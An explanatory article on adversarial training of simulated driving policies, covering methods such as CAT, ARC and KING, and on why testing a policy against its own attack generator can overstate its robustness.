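# Testing robust driving policies on real safety-relevant scenarios and on attacks they were not trained against

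## How driving policies are trained against attacks and then tested

A driving policy is a program that turns what a vehicle observes into steering, throttle and braking. Researchers often train one in simulation by reinforcement learning. The program drives through a scene and receives a score, and over many thousands of drives a learning algorithm shifts it towards the actions that scored well. Several groups add attacks to this training by steering another simulated vehicle into the policy's path, so that the policy meets emergencies far more often than it would in ordinary traffic. The resulting policy often crashes less than one trained only on ordinary traffic, though how much less depends heavily on the test.

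A cut-in attack can start from an uneventful recording. For example, a car carrying sensors drives in the right-hand lane of a city street, a second car drives a little ahead of it in the lane to the left, and both keep their lanes for nine seconds. *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of starting point a base scenario. It consists of the paths of all the road users, a map with lanes and traffic lights, and labels for two of the vehicles: the ego vehicle, which the driving policy will control, and the adversary, whose behaviour will be altered.

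A generator is a method that turns base scenarios into dangerous ones. It typically keeps the first second of the recording and gives the adversary a new path for the rest, so that the left-hand car now crosses the lane line with a few metres to spare. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its generator with this kind of cut-in, where the policy has to learn to slow down and yield.

The policy gets no warning of the attack. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it receives 72 simulated laser readings of objects within 50 metres, the vehicle's own steering, heading and speed, and the distance and direction of the next two checkpoints on its route. It outputs two numbers between −1 and 1. One sets the steering, and the other controls the accelerator when positive and the brake when negative.

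### Why researchers alter recordings

Dangerous cut-ins happen on real roads, but too rarely for a researcher to collect many quickly. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) that there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, or one death in roughly 91 million miles. Less serious crashes and near misses are much more common but still rare. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search through 6.39 million miles of driving logs at Waymo, the robotaxi company, for unusual and difficult situations. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers then discarded some 70 per cent of that. The remaining 0.03 per cent of the original miles includes construction zones and furniture in the road as well as cut-ins, so the share with a near miss is presumably even smaller.

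In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) explain why the scarcity of dangerous events hurts learning as well as testing. A learning algorithm uses a batch of driving data to estimate which way to adjust the policy. Suppose that ordinary driving contributes nothing, on average, to the right adjustment but still adds noise. Under the assumptions of their theorem, an estimate from all the data has at least 1/*p* times the variance of one that counts only the dangerous events, where *p* is the share of dangerous events in the data. If that share is one in a thousand, the variance is at least a thousand times as large. The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because a safer policy meets fewer dangerous events to learn from. For testing on natural traffic, Liu and Feng put the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles.

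A generator avoids this problem by creating only the rare part of a scene. Stoler and colleagues prefer altering a recording, which keeps its realistic properties, to building a dangerous scene from scratch, which is painstaking. The altered vehicle is less realistic because its path comes from the generator. Stoler and colleagues complain that existing generators often send the adversary straight at the ego vehicle with no attempt to avoid a collision, which is not how people drive.

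### The training objective

A stock of attacks that researchers prepare before training has an obvious weakness: the policy can overfit to the stock. In closed-loop adversarial training the generator instead makes new attacks against the policy as the policy changes. Zhang and colleagues write the aim as a max-min problem, which with their reward filled in reads

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(d_t-\eta\,c_t\right)\right]$$

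Here π is the driving policy and *f* is the way the surrounding traffic moves. At each time step *t*, *d* is the distance gained towards the destination, *c* is 1 if the ego vehicle collides with something and 0 if it does not, and η sets the cost of a collision. The expectation averages over the drives that π and *f* produce together. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For any given policy, find the traffic that pushes its score as low as possible; then choose the policy whose worst score is highest. (The reward in their simulator also subtracts a penalty for leaving the road.)

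The set 𝓕 limits the adversary to traffic behaviour that counts as realistic. Without that limit, the adversary could ram the ego vehicle in every scene, whatever the ego vehicle did, and the policy would learn nothing useful on a road.

Nobody solves the problem exactly, so in practice training alternates between its two halves. The generator compares the policy's recent drives in a scene with a few dozen plausible paths for the adversary and picks a path likely to end in a collision. The policy then drives the altered scene, and the algorithm updates the policy. The inner minimum therefore covers only attacks this generator can propose. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which sets up the same game, raises a second objection. Earlier generators look only for collisions, while the policy's score also includes factors such as progress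 and comfort, so a policy may become good at avoiding particular collisions but stay weak elsewhere.

### The recordings and the simulator

Many of the experiments take their base scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, introduced in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021). The dataset contains about 104,000 segments of 20 seconds each, 574 hours in total, from six US cities. It gives the position, size, heading and velocity of the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in range ten times a second, along with lane lines, crosswalks and traffic signals. Waymo cuts the segments into 9.1-second scenes for most purposes.

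Waymo's researchers chose the segments by searching a far larger archive for interactions such as merges, unprotected turns and close passes, and labelled the two road users involved. Attack builders can use these labels to help choose which vehicle to turn into the adversary. But interactions are usually harmless, and Xu and colleagues, also at Waymo, list the dataset among those that contain mostly uneventful driving. Zhang and colleagues used 500 of its more complex scenes, 400 for training and 100 for testing. Stoler and colleagues used a 500-scene subset from earlier work, with the same split.

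The simulator in both cases is MetaDrive (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), which was designed to import such recordings. It gives up photographic realism to run fast, at up to 300 frames a second on an ordinary computer. Under log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does, so a car behind may drive into an ego vehicle that brakes earlier than the recorded driver did. Alternatively, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule-based controller, can make each vehicle respond to the traffic around it.

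### What the tests measure

In Stoler and colleagues' tests, a simulated drive, or episode, ends when the ego vehicle reaches its goal (success), hits another road user (crash), or crosses a road edge or a yellow median line (out of road). Each rate is the share of episodes with that ending. If a policy swerves off the road to dodge an adversary, the episode counts as out of road and not as a crash. Zhang and colleagues pair the crash rate with route completion, a measure of how far along its route the vehicle gets, which exposes policies that avoid crashes by hardly moving.

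None of these figures distinguishes a comfortable drive from a near miss, so testers use timings for that. Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. If the adversary enters the lane 12 metres ahead at 10 metres per second while the ego vehicle is travelling at 15, the gap closes at 5 metres per second and the TTC is 2.4 seconds. TTC changes from moment to moment, so testers usually summarise a scene by its lowest value. If the adversary were the faster car, TTC would be undefined, however narrow the gap, because the two would not be on a collision course. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) reports the same limit for pedestrians crossing in front of a vehicle.

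Post-encroachment time (PET) suits paths that cross. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines it as the time between one road user leaving a shared conflict area and the other entering it. If a cyclist clears the crossing point at 4.0 seconds and the ego vehicle arrives at 4.8, the PET is 0.8 seconds. Unlike TTC, which is a forecast, PET describes what took place. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) assigns collisions a PET of 0 and, for cut-ins, replaces PET with two measures that better fit a sudden lane change. Both TTC and PET can also be used to find dangerous recordings. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* selects some scenes with a lowest TTC under 0.4 seconds and others with a PET under 1.0 second.

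### What a test can hold out

Test scenarios are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training scenarios, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The same scenario can be either, depending on what the policy trained on. A hard cut-in from a Waymo log is out-of-distribution for a policy that trained on empty roads, but in-distribution for one that trained on a thousand cut-ins from the same logs.

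An experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates this without any attacks. They trained policies on artificial road networks, which MetaDrive assembles from standard blocks. Policies trained on more networks succeeded more often on new artificial networks, but not on 100 recorded Waymo scenes. Both test sets were new to the policies, but only the Waymo scenes came from a different source from the training data.

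When a test includes attacks, more things can be held out of training. Zhang and colleagues test CAT on 100 base scenes that were not used in training, but with the same generator that attacked the policy in training, which makes this an own-generator test. A policy could do well on it by learning how that generator tends to attack, and using new scenes would not reveal this. Stoler and colleagues call such testing effectively in-distribution, and list CAT among several works that rely on it.

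In a cross-generator test, a policy trained against one attack generator is tested on base scenes altered by another. A policy trained against one style of cut-in, for example, may now face a vehicle that slows down in its path. A good result is stronger evidence of robustness when the two generators differ more. The CAT and SEAL generators both draw candidate paths from the same motion-prediction model, so attacks from one are not very new to a policy trained against the other, although the two choose among the candidates differently and SEAL's adversary can react during the drive.

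A real-scenario test excludes generated scenarios, and the policy drives through recorded or reconstructed traffic in which nobody has altered an adversary. This can easily be the least demanding test, because the policy may have trained on similar traffic. Stoler and colleagues follow a training schedule from CAT in which each base scene has only some chance of including an attack, and that chance rises during training. The policy has therefore already driven through many unaltered recordings, and a further hundred from the same 500 scenes add little that is new. To measure how a policy handles danger, a real-scenario test needs safety-relevant scenarios, which are scenes with a crash, a near miss, or a hazard that someone avoided by acting in time.

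### Crash reduction

A policy's raw crash rate depends on both how well it drives and how hard the test set is, so it can mislead. In a hypothetical example, two policies drive the same two test sets of 100 scenes each. One set contains attacks by the generator used in training, and the other contains hard scenes from real recordings. The policies differ only in whether their training included attacks.

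| Invented test set | Crash rate, trained without attacks | Crash rate, trained with attacks | Crash reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by the training generator | 50% | 28% | 22 points |
| Hard recorded scenes | 22% | 20% | 2 points |

Crash reduction is the crash rate of a policy trained without attacks minus that of a policy trained with them, on the same test set. It was 22 percentage points on the first set but only two on the second, which consists of recorded scenes. The attack-trained policy crashed in 28 per cent of the first set and 20 per cent of the second. Its lower crash rate on the second set does not show that its robustness carried over to real traffic, or grew, because the recorded scenes were easier to begin with. The policy trained without attacks crashed in only 22 per cent of them.

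No training method could have gained more than 22 points on the recorded scenes, so it helps to compare the share of crashes prevented as well, which is 44 per cent against 9. A difference of two crashes in a hundred scenes could also disappear with another training run.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* reports crash rates averaged over six learning algorithms. On attacks by the CAT generator, policies trained on unaltered recordings crashed in 36.8 per cent of scenes and policies trained against CAT crashed in 31.3 per cent, a reduction of 5.5 points. The reduction was 3.2 points on attacks by another generator, SAGE, and 2.6 points on unaltered recordings. The benefit was therefore largest on the generator used in training. This ordering is uncertain, because crash rates varied by roughly three points between training runs of the same algorithm. It also depends on the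 measure, since the share of crashes prevented was larger on unaltered recordings (12 per cent) than on SAGE attacks (9 per cent).

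## CAT: testing a policy on attacks from its own generator

CAT, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, is worth examining as an example of testing a policy on attacks from the generator used to train it, because several later groups have reused CAT's generator, its test or both.

### How CAT chooses an attack

Zhang and colleagues first simplify the inner half of the max-min problem. If the policy always heads for its destination and a drive ends at the first collision, other traffic lowers the policy's score most by hitting it. They then look for the adversary path that is most probable given a collision. Bayes' rule splits this probability into three factors: how likely a vehicle is to take the path, how likely the ego vehicle is to drive a particular path, and how likely the two paths are to collide.

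DenseTNT, a motion-prediction model, supplies the first factor. It uses the map and the first second of the recording to propose 32 candidate paths for the adversary over the next eight seconds, and it gives each path a probability, called its prior.

A prediction model would predict the ego vehicle's path poorly, because such models learn from human drivers and a half-trained policy does not drive like one. CAT therefore stores the policy's last five drives through each scene. It weights each drive by the product of the probabilities that the policy assigned to its actions in it.

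The collision factor is a matter of geometry. CAT lays each candidate path over each stored drive and checks, step by step, whether the outlines of the two vehicles touch. If they first touch at step *k*, the pair counts for 0.99 to the power *k*, and if they never touch it counts for nothing. The decay allows for the growing uncertainty of a prediction. At ten steps a second, a collision after one second counts for 0.90 and a collision at the end of the eight seconds for 0.45. Altogether, the score of candidate *i* is

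$$\text{score}_i = p_i\sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j\,c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij}=\begin{cases}0.99^{k} & \text{if the vehicles first touch at step } k\\ 0 & \text{if they never touch}\end{cases}$$

where *p* is the candidate's prior and *w* is the weight of a stored drive. The adversary takes the candidate with the highest score.

An invented example with three candidates and two stored drives shows how the factors trade off. The ego vehicle kept its speed in the first drive, which has a weight of 0.6, and slowed early in the second, which has a weight of 0.4.

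| Candidate path | Prior | Against drive one (0.6) | Against drive two (0.4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.70 | no contact | no contact | 0 |
| Gentle cut-in | 0.25 | contact at step 30 (0.740) | no contact | 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.740 = 0.111 |
| Hard swerve | 0.05 | contact at step 20 (0.818) | contact at step 25 (0.778) | 0.05 × (0.6 × 0.818 + 0.4 × 0.778) = 0.040 |

The gentle cut-in scores higher, 0.111 to 0.040, although the hard swerve would have hit the ego vehicle in both drives, and sooner. Without the priors, the hard swerve would score higher, 0.80 to 0.44. The prior protects CAT against absurd attacks, strongly enough here that the gentle cut-in would still score higher if its prior were only 0.10.

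Closing the loop means that the attack changes as the policy learns. Suppose the policy trains on the gentle cut-in and learns to slow early every time. Once new drives have replaced the old ones in the store, the gentle cut-in no longer collides with any of them, so its score drops to zero and the hard swerve becomes the attack.

CAT's attacks match the current policy less closely than the example suggests. CAT draws its 400 training scenes at random, so a given scene comes up about once in 400 drives, and its five stored drives reach back over roughly 2,000 drives of training. The attacks are therefore in effect built against a slightly outdated policy. They also in effect assume that the ego vehicle won't dodge, because the stored drives record where it went in earlier encounters, which may differ from where it will go when it sees the new path.

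Only one vehicle attacks in each scene, the one Waymo labelled as interacting with the ego vehicle. CAT moves the others just enough to stop them from running into each other. Zhang and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that most accidents involve two road users.

The method's main practical advantage is speed. Choosing an attack takes about 3.3 seconds per scene with five stored drives, compared with two and a half minutes for STRIVE, an earlier generator that adjusts the traffic by gradient-based search. Remaking attacks throughout training would take days at STRIVE's pace.

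### The test and its results

Zhang and colleagues used the same learning algorithm to train four groups of policies on the 400 training scenes. The first group drove only in unaltered recordings. The second faced attacks from a simple rule that bends the labelled vehicle's path through points on the ego vehicle's route. The third faced CAT attacks prepared in advance against the recorded human driver, and the fourth faced CAT attacks remade during training.

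Each finished policy then drove the 100 held-out scenes twice, first under log replay and then after CAT had altered each scene with a new attack against that particular policy.

| Training | Crash rate, log replay | Crash rate, CAT attacks | Route completion, CAT attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 19.89% | 43.33% | 63.48% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.61% | 30.31% | 56.68% |
| CAT attacks prepared in advance | 17.15% | 36.96% | 63.48% |
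| CAT attacks remade during training | 13.43% | 28.15% | 67.62% |

Full CAT training lowered the crash rate on CAT's own attacks from 43.33 to 28.15 per cent, a drop of 15.2 points. Both figures come from the same 100 base scenes, but the attacks differ because CAT generates them separately for each policy. Under log replay, the rate fell from 19.89 to 13.43 per cent, or 6.5 points. Remaking the attacks during training mattered a good deal, as policies trained on attacks prepared in advance by the same generator improved less than half as much on the altered scenes.

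Measured in percentage points, the benefit is more than twice as large on attacks as on ordinary traffic. As a share of crashes prevented, it is almost the same, 35 per cent against 32. The results on ordinary held-out scenes therefore show no sign that the policy had merely learned the patterns in CAT's attacks.

That is less reassuring than it sounds. The crash rates vary by one to two points between runs, so the true fall under log replay could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to two fifths, and a moderate gap would not show. The recordings also come from the same 500 scenes as the training data, so both tests are close to what the policy trained on. And a crash under log replay need not involve a real hazard. The rule-based Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 34 per cent of the unaltered scenes, although the human driver crashed in none of them.

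Later reruns of CAT found much smaller reductions. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) used CAT as a baseline, with 382 training scenes and 98 test scenes from the same Waymo dataset. Training with CAT lowered the policy's crash rate from 40.31 to 35.77 per cent in adversarial scenes and from 18.65 to 15.95 per cent in normal ones, reductions of 4.5 and 2.7 percentage points. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reported similar average reductions of 5.5 and 2.6 points.

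Jian Sun and Wei Ma co-wrote both rerun papers, so the two reruns are not independent of each other. Results from the same kind of test fell by a factor of three, from 15 points to 5, though differences in scenes, algorithms or training length may account for part of the drop. In both reruns, as in the original, the share of crashes prevented was similar on attacks and on unaltered recordings (11 and 14 per cent for Mei and colleagues, 15 and 12 per cent in the other paper).

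### Why new scenes are not enough

New base scenes do not add new kinds of danger, so a policy can benefit from any pattern in CAT's attacks without becoming safer against hazards that lack that pattern.

The most basic regularity in the attacks comes from the predictor, DenseTNT, which proposes paths that vehicles in its training data tend to take. Its 32 candidates may not include the path of a driver who falls asleep and drifts across the line at a shallow angle. If they don't, the policy never practises against such a driver, and the test cannot reveal the omission. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* adds that this problem gets worse as the policy improves, because its remaining weaknesses move towards paths that a fixed predictor rarely proposes. The adversary also follows its chosen path to the end, whatever the ego vehicle does. A policy could learn that a car that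 has started to cut in will continue as predicted, which would also be true in every altered test scene.

The selection rule narrows the attacks further. Among paths that hit the stored drives, it gives higher scores to those that the predictor assigns a high probability and to those that collide early. A slowly developing hazard, or an unusual manoeuvre such as the hard swerve in the example, is chosen only when no more ordinary path scores higher. The test uses the same rule, so its attacks will also be skewed towards likely paths and early collisions.

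In CAT's scenes, only one vehicle attacks, and the rest roughly follow their recorded paths. Swerving into the next lane may therefore work far more often than it would on a road where a second driver is also reacting to the emergency. Pedestrians and cyclists never attack, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. They also acknowledge that 500 scenes cannot cover every accident-prone situation.

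The generator's goal is also narrower than the policy's. By default, MetaDrive subtracts 1 from the policy's reward for hitting a vehicle and 10 for leaving the road, but CAT never tries to make the policy leave the road. Its derivation assumes that only collisions lower the score. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* instead let the attacker target the policy's whole reward, and the attacks also made vehicles stall at junctions or stray from their route. CAT's test would record such failures only indirectly, as lower route completion.

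The rule-based policies in Zhang and colleagues' table partly show how much all this inflates the result, because CAT's attacks are a cross-generator test for them. If training on CAT mainly taught a policy to handle CAT's particular patterns of attack, the CAT-trained policies should do far better than policies that had not trained on it. The CAT-trained policies crashed only about two points less often, 28.15 against 30.31 per cent, which is within the variation between runs. But the rule-based policies also covered 11 points less of their route, and some of their safety probably came from driving timidly. The comparison is consistent with a modest advantage from being tested on the generator used in training, or with no advantage in crash rate and a clear one in efficiency.

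Zhang and colleagues did not report the reverse test, in which a CAT-trained policy faces attacks from the rule. Later groups tested CAT-trained policies on attacks from other generators. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* found a smaller reduction in points on such attacks, and Stoler and colleagues also tested CAT-trained policies on hard recorded scenes.

*RiskStage* (2026) shows that testing a policy on scenes from its own generator can mislead a developer about how much generated data to train on. RiskStage alters scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. The researchers fine-tuned three driving models on mixtures in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the scenes were altered. On test scenes from the same generator, all three models collided least after training on altered scenes alone. In HUGSIM, a separate simulator, all three scored best when 25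 or 50 per cent of the training scenes were altered. The results may differ partly because the first test only checks the path a model plans, while in HUGSIM the model drives.

### The case for attacks remade against the finished policy

One argument for CAT's test is that the generator creates a new attack for each test scene, based on how the finished policy drives in it. Because the scenes are also new, a policy would gain little from having memorised particular attacks during training.

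With a fixed set of attacks, the crash rate can fall for reasons unrelated to driving skill. Suppose a tester collects scenes in which an untrained policy crashes and then runs a trained policy on them. An attack timed to hit the untrained policy at a junction may miss any policy that arrives a second later, even one that drives no more safely. CAT avoids this problem by remaking the attack to match the later arrival.

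The attacks are also fairly varied. Zhang and colleagues show examples of nine types from NHTSA's classification of situations that lead to crashes. They also show trained policies responding to attacks, for example by yielding to a cut-in, overtaking a car that slows down or keeping clear of one that turns across the road, which are useful skills against any attacker.

The test still searches only lightly for attacks. CAT uses one stored drive instead of the five it uses in training, which weakens the attack. Against a policy that Zhang and colleagues had trained beforehand, the attack succeeded in 62 per cent of scenes with one stored drive and 69 per cent with five. Against the Intelligent Driver Model, the figures were 71 and 86 per cent. The stored drive also predates the attack, so a policy that brakes in response is no longer where CAT predicted. A more persistent tester could observe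 that reaction, choose a new attack based on it, and repeat until the policy crashed or no candidates remained.

The 28 per cent therefore counts crashes from one attempt per scene with 32 paths to choose from, and a bad driver could cause crashes more often than that in these scenes. The figure also doesn't exclude unavoidable crashes. Mei and colleagues tested a rule-based expert, which is given the other vehicles' future paths, against DenseTNT's candidates. It crashed or covered too little of its route on 606 of them, about 4 per cent. The share is presumably higher among the attacks that CAT selects, because CAT looks for collisions. Some of the remaining crashes may therefore have been unavoidable whatever the policy, and the test could understate how much training helped against survivable attacks.

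Policies trained with CAT crash less often than policies trained without attacks on unfamiliar scenes, against an attacker of this type given one earlier drive by each policy. The reduction does not come from driving shorter distances. This is a worthwhile result, and a method that failed here would hardly be worth testing elsewhere. The test does not show how the policy handles a vehicle that changes course halfway, two vehicles at once, or a hazard that DenseTNT would not have predicted.

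### Practice in 2026

Testing a policy on attacks from its own generator remains common. Mei and colleagues kept CAT's DenseTNT predictor, 32 candidates and selection rule, but fine-tuned the predictor towards attacks that their expert could survive, which cut the number of failures from 606 to 20. They also chose training scenes based on where a second model predicted the current policy would fail. Their full method had a crash rate of 31.37 per cent in adversarial scenes and 11.80 per cent in normal ones, compared with 35.77 and 15.95 per cent for plain CAT.

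They tested on nothing else, and they do not specify whether the original or the fine-tuned generator made the adversarial test scenes. Either way, both training and testing would use DenseTNT's candidates and CAT's rule. The improvement in normal scenes does not have this problem, but those scenes are ordinary recordings.

*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the predictor with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that handles images and text. The nearest vehicle inside a danger zone becomes the adversary, a table of rules assigns it a manoeuvre such as sudden braking or a cut-in, and Gemini edits its path accordingly. The team trained the policies in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested them in that town and two new ones. In the "challenging" half of the test, VILTA's own editing module again controlled the adversary, so the policies faced the same attacker in the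 new towns as in training.

Averaged over the three towns, the VILTA-trained policy crashed in 34 per cent of challenging drives. A policy trained without such attacks crashed in 48 per cent, and a policy trained with CAT in 57 per cent. In normal traffic the three were much closer, at 21, 25 and 29 per cent. The large gap on challenging drives may arise because only the VILTA-trained policy had trained against VILTA's attacks, but it could also reflect better training, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The samples are also small, apparently ten drives per town for each of three training runs, judging by the reported rates.

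In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues trained VILTA's policy with one attack for every eight normal scenes instead of one for every two, and its crash rate on VILTA's own attacks in the training town was 30 per cent rather than 50. This goes against the simplest account of overfitting, in which more training on a generator's attacks always improves the policy's score on them.

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a cross-generator test. Its generator uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to cause crashes that a driver could still physically avoid. For each of eight types of traffic situation, the researchers fine-tuned a separate policy on eight routes and tested it on two others. The test pool mixed scenes from more than one generator. Fine-tuning on ScenePilot's scenes cut the average crash rate from 85.4 per cent to 7.2 per cent, while fine-tuning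 on scenes from ChatScene, a rival generator, cut it to 13.4 per cent.

The researchers did not split the results by generator. If half the pool came from ScenePilot and half from ChatScene, an average of 7.2 per cent could mean no crashes on the familiar half and about 14 per cent on the other. The starting figure of 85.4 per cent is also high in large part because the researchers generated the scenes against the policy before fine-tuning and kept the most dangerous ones. They did not remake the scenes after fine-tuning, so the test has the fixed-set flaw that CAT's procedure avoids.

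There are two more reasons to be cautious about these results. Ruan and colleagues evaluated several saved versions of each policy and reported the one with the lowest crash rate among those that completed more than 30 per cent of the route, a condition meant to exclude policies that had learned to stop. The policy also receives only four numbers as input, one of which indicates whether there is a vehicle in front. It can therefore hardly distinguish one style of attack from another, so slowing down in general may explain much of the gain.

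CAT's own benchmark is also still in use. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it in November in *SAFER* to test a driving planner in regular and safety-critical traffic. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains with CAT-style attacks and reports results on normal and adversarial Waymo scenes.

*Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) is one exception. It compares policies trained on 1,000 scenarios from each of four generators, including CAT and SEAL, with a policy trained on 1,000 unaltered recordings. It tests them partly on recorded Waymo scenes that a separate scoring method ranked in the most dangerous fifth of the dataset. None of the four generators was used to make these scenes.

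## ARC, KING and asymmetric self-play: testing on hazards from another source

CAT's test uses new scenes but keeps the attack method from training. Three experiments published between 2021 and 2024 also changed the source of the hazards. ARC tested a driving policy on adversaries from new training runs, KING tested one on hazards written by people, and asymmetric self-play used a separate set of scripted emergencies.

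### A new adversary and a new kind of adversary

Suppose a policy has trained behind a car that tries to cause a crash by braking. A car that brakes at different moments is a new adversary of the same kind, but a car that cuts in from the next lane is a new kind of adversary, because a car that can only brake and accelerate can never learn to cut in.

A policy trained to withstand one adversary can still fail against another found by the same method. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained adversaries to beat policies that had learned by self-play, which means competing against copies of themselves. Retraining a beaten policy against its adversary protected it from that adversary, but when they repeated the attack, they found another that beat the retrained policy, this time by physically getting in its way.

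Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, tested the two kinds of novelty separately on simulated walking robots. Their adversary adds a small disturbance to each of the robot's motor commands. They trained the same robot several times from different random starts and swapped adversaries between the runs. A robot trained against one adversary scored well against it but far worse against adversaries from other runs. Robots trained against three adversaries still performed well after the swap. The researchers explain this with the example of a robot walking in wind that always comes from the north. The robot learns to lean north, and a south wind knocks it over.

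They then changed the friction of individual body parts, which the adversary could not imitate. On this test, a one-legged robot scored an average of 472 points without adversaries in training, 913 with one and 1,598 with three. A four-legged robot scored 2,908, 3,206 and 3,272, so the second and third adversaries added almost nothing. Training against several adversaries can therefore help with a new kind of disturbance, but the benefit differed greatly between the two robots. The test slightly favours the method, because the researchers had tuned their training settings on other changes of mass and friction.

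### ARC: new adversaries from the same method

In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) studied one car following another on a highway. The policy drives the following car, called the ego vehicle, and controls only its accelerator and brake. It observes the ego vehicle's speed, its speed relative to the car in front, and its headway, which is the gap in metres divided by the ego vehicle's speed. The policy first learned to imitate a simulator's built-in driver, which keeps a headway of two seconds.

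The adversary drives the car in front and is trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward is 1 divided by the headway, capped at 100, so the reward is highest when the follower hits the car in front. Kuutti and colleagues limited the adversary's speed to between 12 and 30 metres per second and its acceleration to between −6 and 2 metres per second squared. These limits are meant to ensure that a good follower could avoid every collision.

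The researchers then fine-tuned several versions of the following policy. Some faced one adversary that had finished learning. Others faced between one and 50 adversaries that kept learning alongside the policy, each in its own copy of the simulation. All but one version included a penalty for departing from what the original policy would have done, to preserve its ordinary driving.

To test each finished policy, Kuutti and colleagues trained five new adversaries against it for 2,500 episodes each. This attack is more persistent than CAT's single attempt per scene.

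| Fine-tuning | Collisions in ordinary driving | Average headway in ordinary driving | Average collisions with a new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 s | 800 |
| One fixed adversary, no penalty | 0 | 21.1 s | 0 |
| One fixed adversary | 55 | 3.3 s | 2,490 |
| One adversary that keeps learning | 0 | 2.0 s | 1,150 |
| Five | 0 | 2.0 s | 456 |
| Ten | 0 | 2.0 s | 224 |
| 25 | 0 | 2.0 s | 78 |
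| 50 | 0 | 2.0 s | 320 |

With the penalty in place, training against a fixed adversary made the policy worse on both tests. It crashed 55 times in ordinary driving, where the original policy had never crashed, and in nearly every episode against the new adversaries. Kuutti and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the one adversary. A test against that same adversary could easily have missed the problem.

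Without the penalty, the policy never crashed, the best crash count in the table, but only because it stayed an average of 585 metres behind the car in front.

Letting the single adversary keep learning restored ordinary driving, but the policy still crashed more often against new adversaries than the original policy had. Only training against several adversaries improved on the original, by up to 90 per cent with 25 adversaries. The result was worse with 50, perhaps because every version had the same total amount of training, which left only about 50 episodes for each adversary.

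The counts cover all of each new adversary's training, including the early episodes before it had learned to attack. The first collision came after 245 episodes on average against the original policy, and after 1,146 against the policy fine-tuned with 25 adversaries. After its first collision, the original policy crashed in roughly 35 per cent of the remaining episodes, and the fine-tuned policy in roughly 6 per cent. Fine-tuning therefore both delayed the first collision and made later ones less frequent, although an adversary trained for longer might have caused more collisions.

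In ARC, the test hazards are very close to the training hazards. The new adversaries are trained with the same learning method, reward, and limits on speed and acceleration, and they can still attack only by changing speed in front of the ego vehicle. Kuutti and colleagues describe the result as robustness to out-of-distribution scenarios. That description is fair if the test scenarios are compared with the ordinary driving the policy first imitated, but much less so if they are compared with the adversaries it was fine-tuned against.

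### KING: hazards written by people

Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, went further from the training source. KING starts with ordinary traffic in the CARLA simulator and describes each nearby vehicle's motion by a steering and an acceleration command at each of 80 steps. With four vehicles, that makes 640 numbers to adjust. It simulates the scene for 20 seconds, with the ego vehicle reacting, and computes the cost

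$$C = \phi_{\text{ego}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{crash}} + \gamma\,\phi_{\text{road}}$$

The first term is the distance between the ego vehicle and the closest adversary. The other two, weighted by λ and γ, penalise adversaries for coming too close to each other and for leaving the road.

KING lowers this cost using a bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. The model gives a car's next position as a smooth function of its present position, heading, speed and commands, so KING can use calculus to work out how a small change in each of the 640 numbers would change the cost. It then shifts them all in the direction that lowers the cost. It repeats the simulation and the adjustment until the ego vehicle crashes or the time budget runs out. The calculation ignores how the ego vehicle would react to each small change, but the next simulation includes that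 reaction. KING found a collision in 82.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 68.3 per cent for the best search method that did not use gradients.

Hanselmann and colleagues attacked a planner that was trained by imitation and receives an exact overhead map of the road and the vehicles around it. They had a rule-based expert drive through the attacks and kept about 300 scenes that it could get through without crashing. They fine-tuned the planner on the expert's driving in four-fifths of these scenes, mixed with ordinary data, and tested it on the remaining scenes.

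The second test used 82 short routes through busy junctions in a different simulated town. Each route had a human-written hazard in which several vehicles enter the junction from different directions at once.

| Fine-tuning data | Crash rate, held-out KING scenes | Crash rate, hand-written junction scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary driving | 57.1% | 19.5% |
| KING scenes and ordinary driving | 28.6% | 8.1% |

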